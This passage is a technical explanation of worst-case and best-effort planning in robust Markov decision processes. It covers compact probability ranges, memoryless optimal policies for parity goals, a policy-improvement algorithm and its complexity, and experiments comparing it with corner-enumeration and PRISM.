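The robot on the landing illustrates the difference. With known probabilities it should take the lift, which gives it a success probability of 5/6, instead of the stairs, which give it 0.8. Now suppose the lift still returns to the landing with probability 0.4, but its probability of going to the cellar could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2. In the worst case the lift reaches the hall with probability 0.4, and

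$$x = 0.4 + 0.4x$$

gives $x = 2/3$. A worst-case planner therefore takes the stairs. If the robot knows only the support, both the stairs and the lift are best-effort.

Worst-case planning doesn't help choose a policy when only the support is known and the environment may be unbounded. The robot at the door could have a chance of success of $\delta/3$, $\delta/9$, $\delta/27$ and so on over successive tries. Since $\delta$ may be arbitrarily small, even trying forever has a worst-case value of 0. Sitting still has the same value, although it isn't best-effort.

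Ranges avoid this if they are *compact*, meaning here that they include their endpoints. "Between 0.01 and 1" is compact, but "anything above 0" isn't. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, proved that if the worst-case value of a parity goal is 1 and the ranges are compact, a deterministic memoryless policy attains that value. Unlike the agent with the biased coin, an agent here can't count on better odds after waiting. The environment may change the probabilities after every step, but in the worst case the odds never improve.

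In 2026, Asadi and colleagues extended this to all values. The ranges are again polytopes, and the environment picks the probabilities separately for each state and action, after the agent chooses the action. Under these conditions, both the agent and the worst-case environment have deterministic memoryless optimal policies for every parity goal. So for an omega-regular goal whose deterministic parity automaton has $m$ states, some policy with at most $m$ memory states is optimal in the worst case.

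As with robust POMDPs, the proof turns the problem into a game with chance in which an opponent picks a corner of each polytope. Earlier work had shown that both players have memoryless optimal policies for parity goals in such games.

Solving that game directly can take too long. Suppose an action has 20 equally likely outcomes, and each probability may be off by up to 0.01. At a corner, ten of the probabilities are as high as possible and ten as low as possible, so there are

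$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

corners for this one action. Asadi and colleagues work with the inequalities that define the polytope instead. Their algorithm keeps one memoryless policy and computes its worst-case success probability from every state, which takes polynomial time. If some action leads to a higher worst-case value in one step, the policy switches to it.

One-step improvements can stop too early. Suppose a robot has to visit room B infinitely often, and its current policy is to return to A from B and then stay in A. This policy has value 0 in both rooms, so moving to B is not a one-step improvement, but a robot that always moves succeeds with probability 1. When no one-step improvement is left, the algorithm therefore looks for states of equal value where the agent could achieve the goal with probability 1 if the environment kept it among them. If it finds some, it switches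 to a policy that achieves the goal there, and otherwise it stops. The environment can then move the agent out of these states only to states whose value is higher on average.

Every round improves the policy, and there are finitely many memoryless policies, so the algorithm ends with an optimal one. It might need exponentially many rounds, though in experiments it took far fewer. On inventory problems it solved instances with about 1,200 states, while the method that lists the corners timed out at a few hundred. On a grid where each move has at most three outcomes, there are few corners to list, and the listing method was about ten times faster.

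Deciding whether the worst-case value reaches a given level is in both NP and coNP, and is at least as hard as the same problem for parity games with chance. The polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games that Kalai reported in late November 2026 would solve those games, but it wouldn't immediately give a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs, because listing the corners can make the game exponentially large.

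### Choosing among worst-case optimal policies

Several policies may perform equally well in the worst case but differently otherwise. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses the best-effort criterion to choose among them. The paper studies discounted rewards instead of yes-or-no goals.

In one example, an agent wants to reach a state that yields a reward. One action takes it there with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is an unknown number between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi$ is 0 and neither action ever works, so every policy is worst-case optimal. But the second action is better for every positive $\xi$, so only the policy that always takes it is best-effort.

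The test with winning, pending and losing policies doesn't work here because it relies on environments that can make any possible history likely, whereas ranges limit how far the probabilities can move. Abate and colleagues prove that some policy is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort, provided the environment chooses the probabilities separately for each state. To find one, they compute all the policies that are optimal in the worst case, then keep those that do best in the best case. If several remain, they compare how fast each policy's return changes as the probabilities move from the worst case towards the best, and from the best case towards the worst.

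One test of the approach used a slippery grid where the agent can make each move in two ways. The first slips with a fixed probability $p$, and the second slips with a probability between $q$ and $p$, where $q < p$. Both have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tends to keep the first optimal action it finds. On a grid of 10,000 states, with the fixed-probability action listed first, it chose the best-effort action in only 21 percent of states. Adding a second run for the best case raised this to 100 percent and increased the total time from 49 to 54 seconds.
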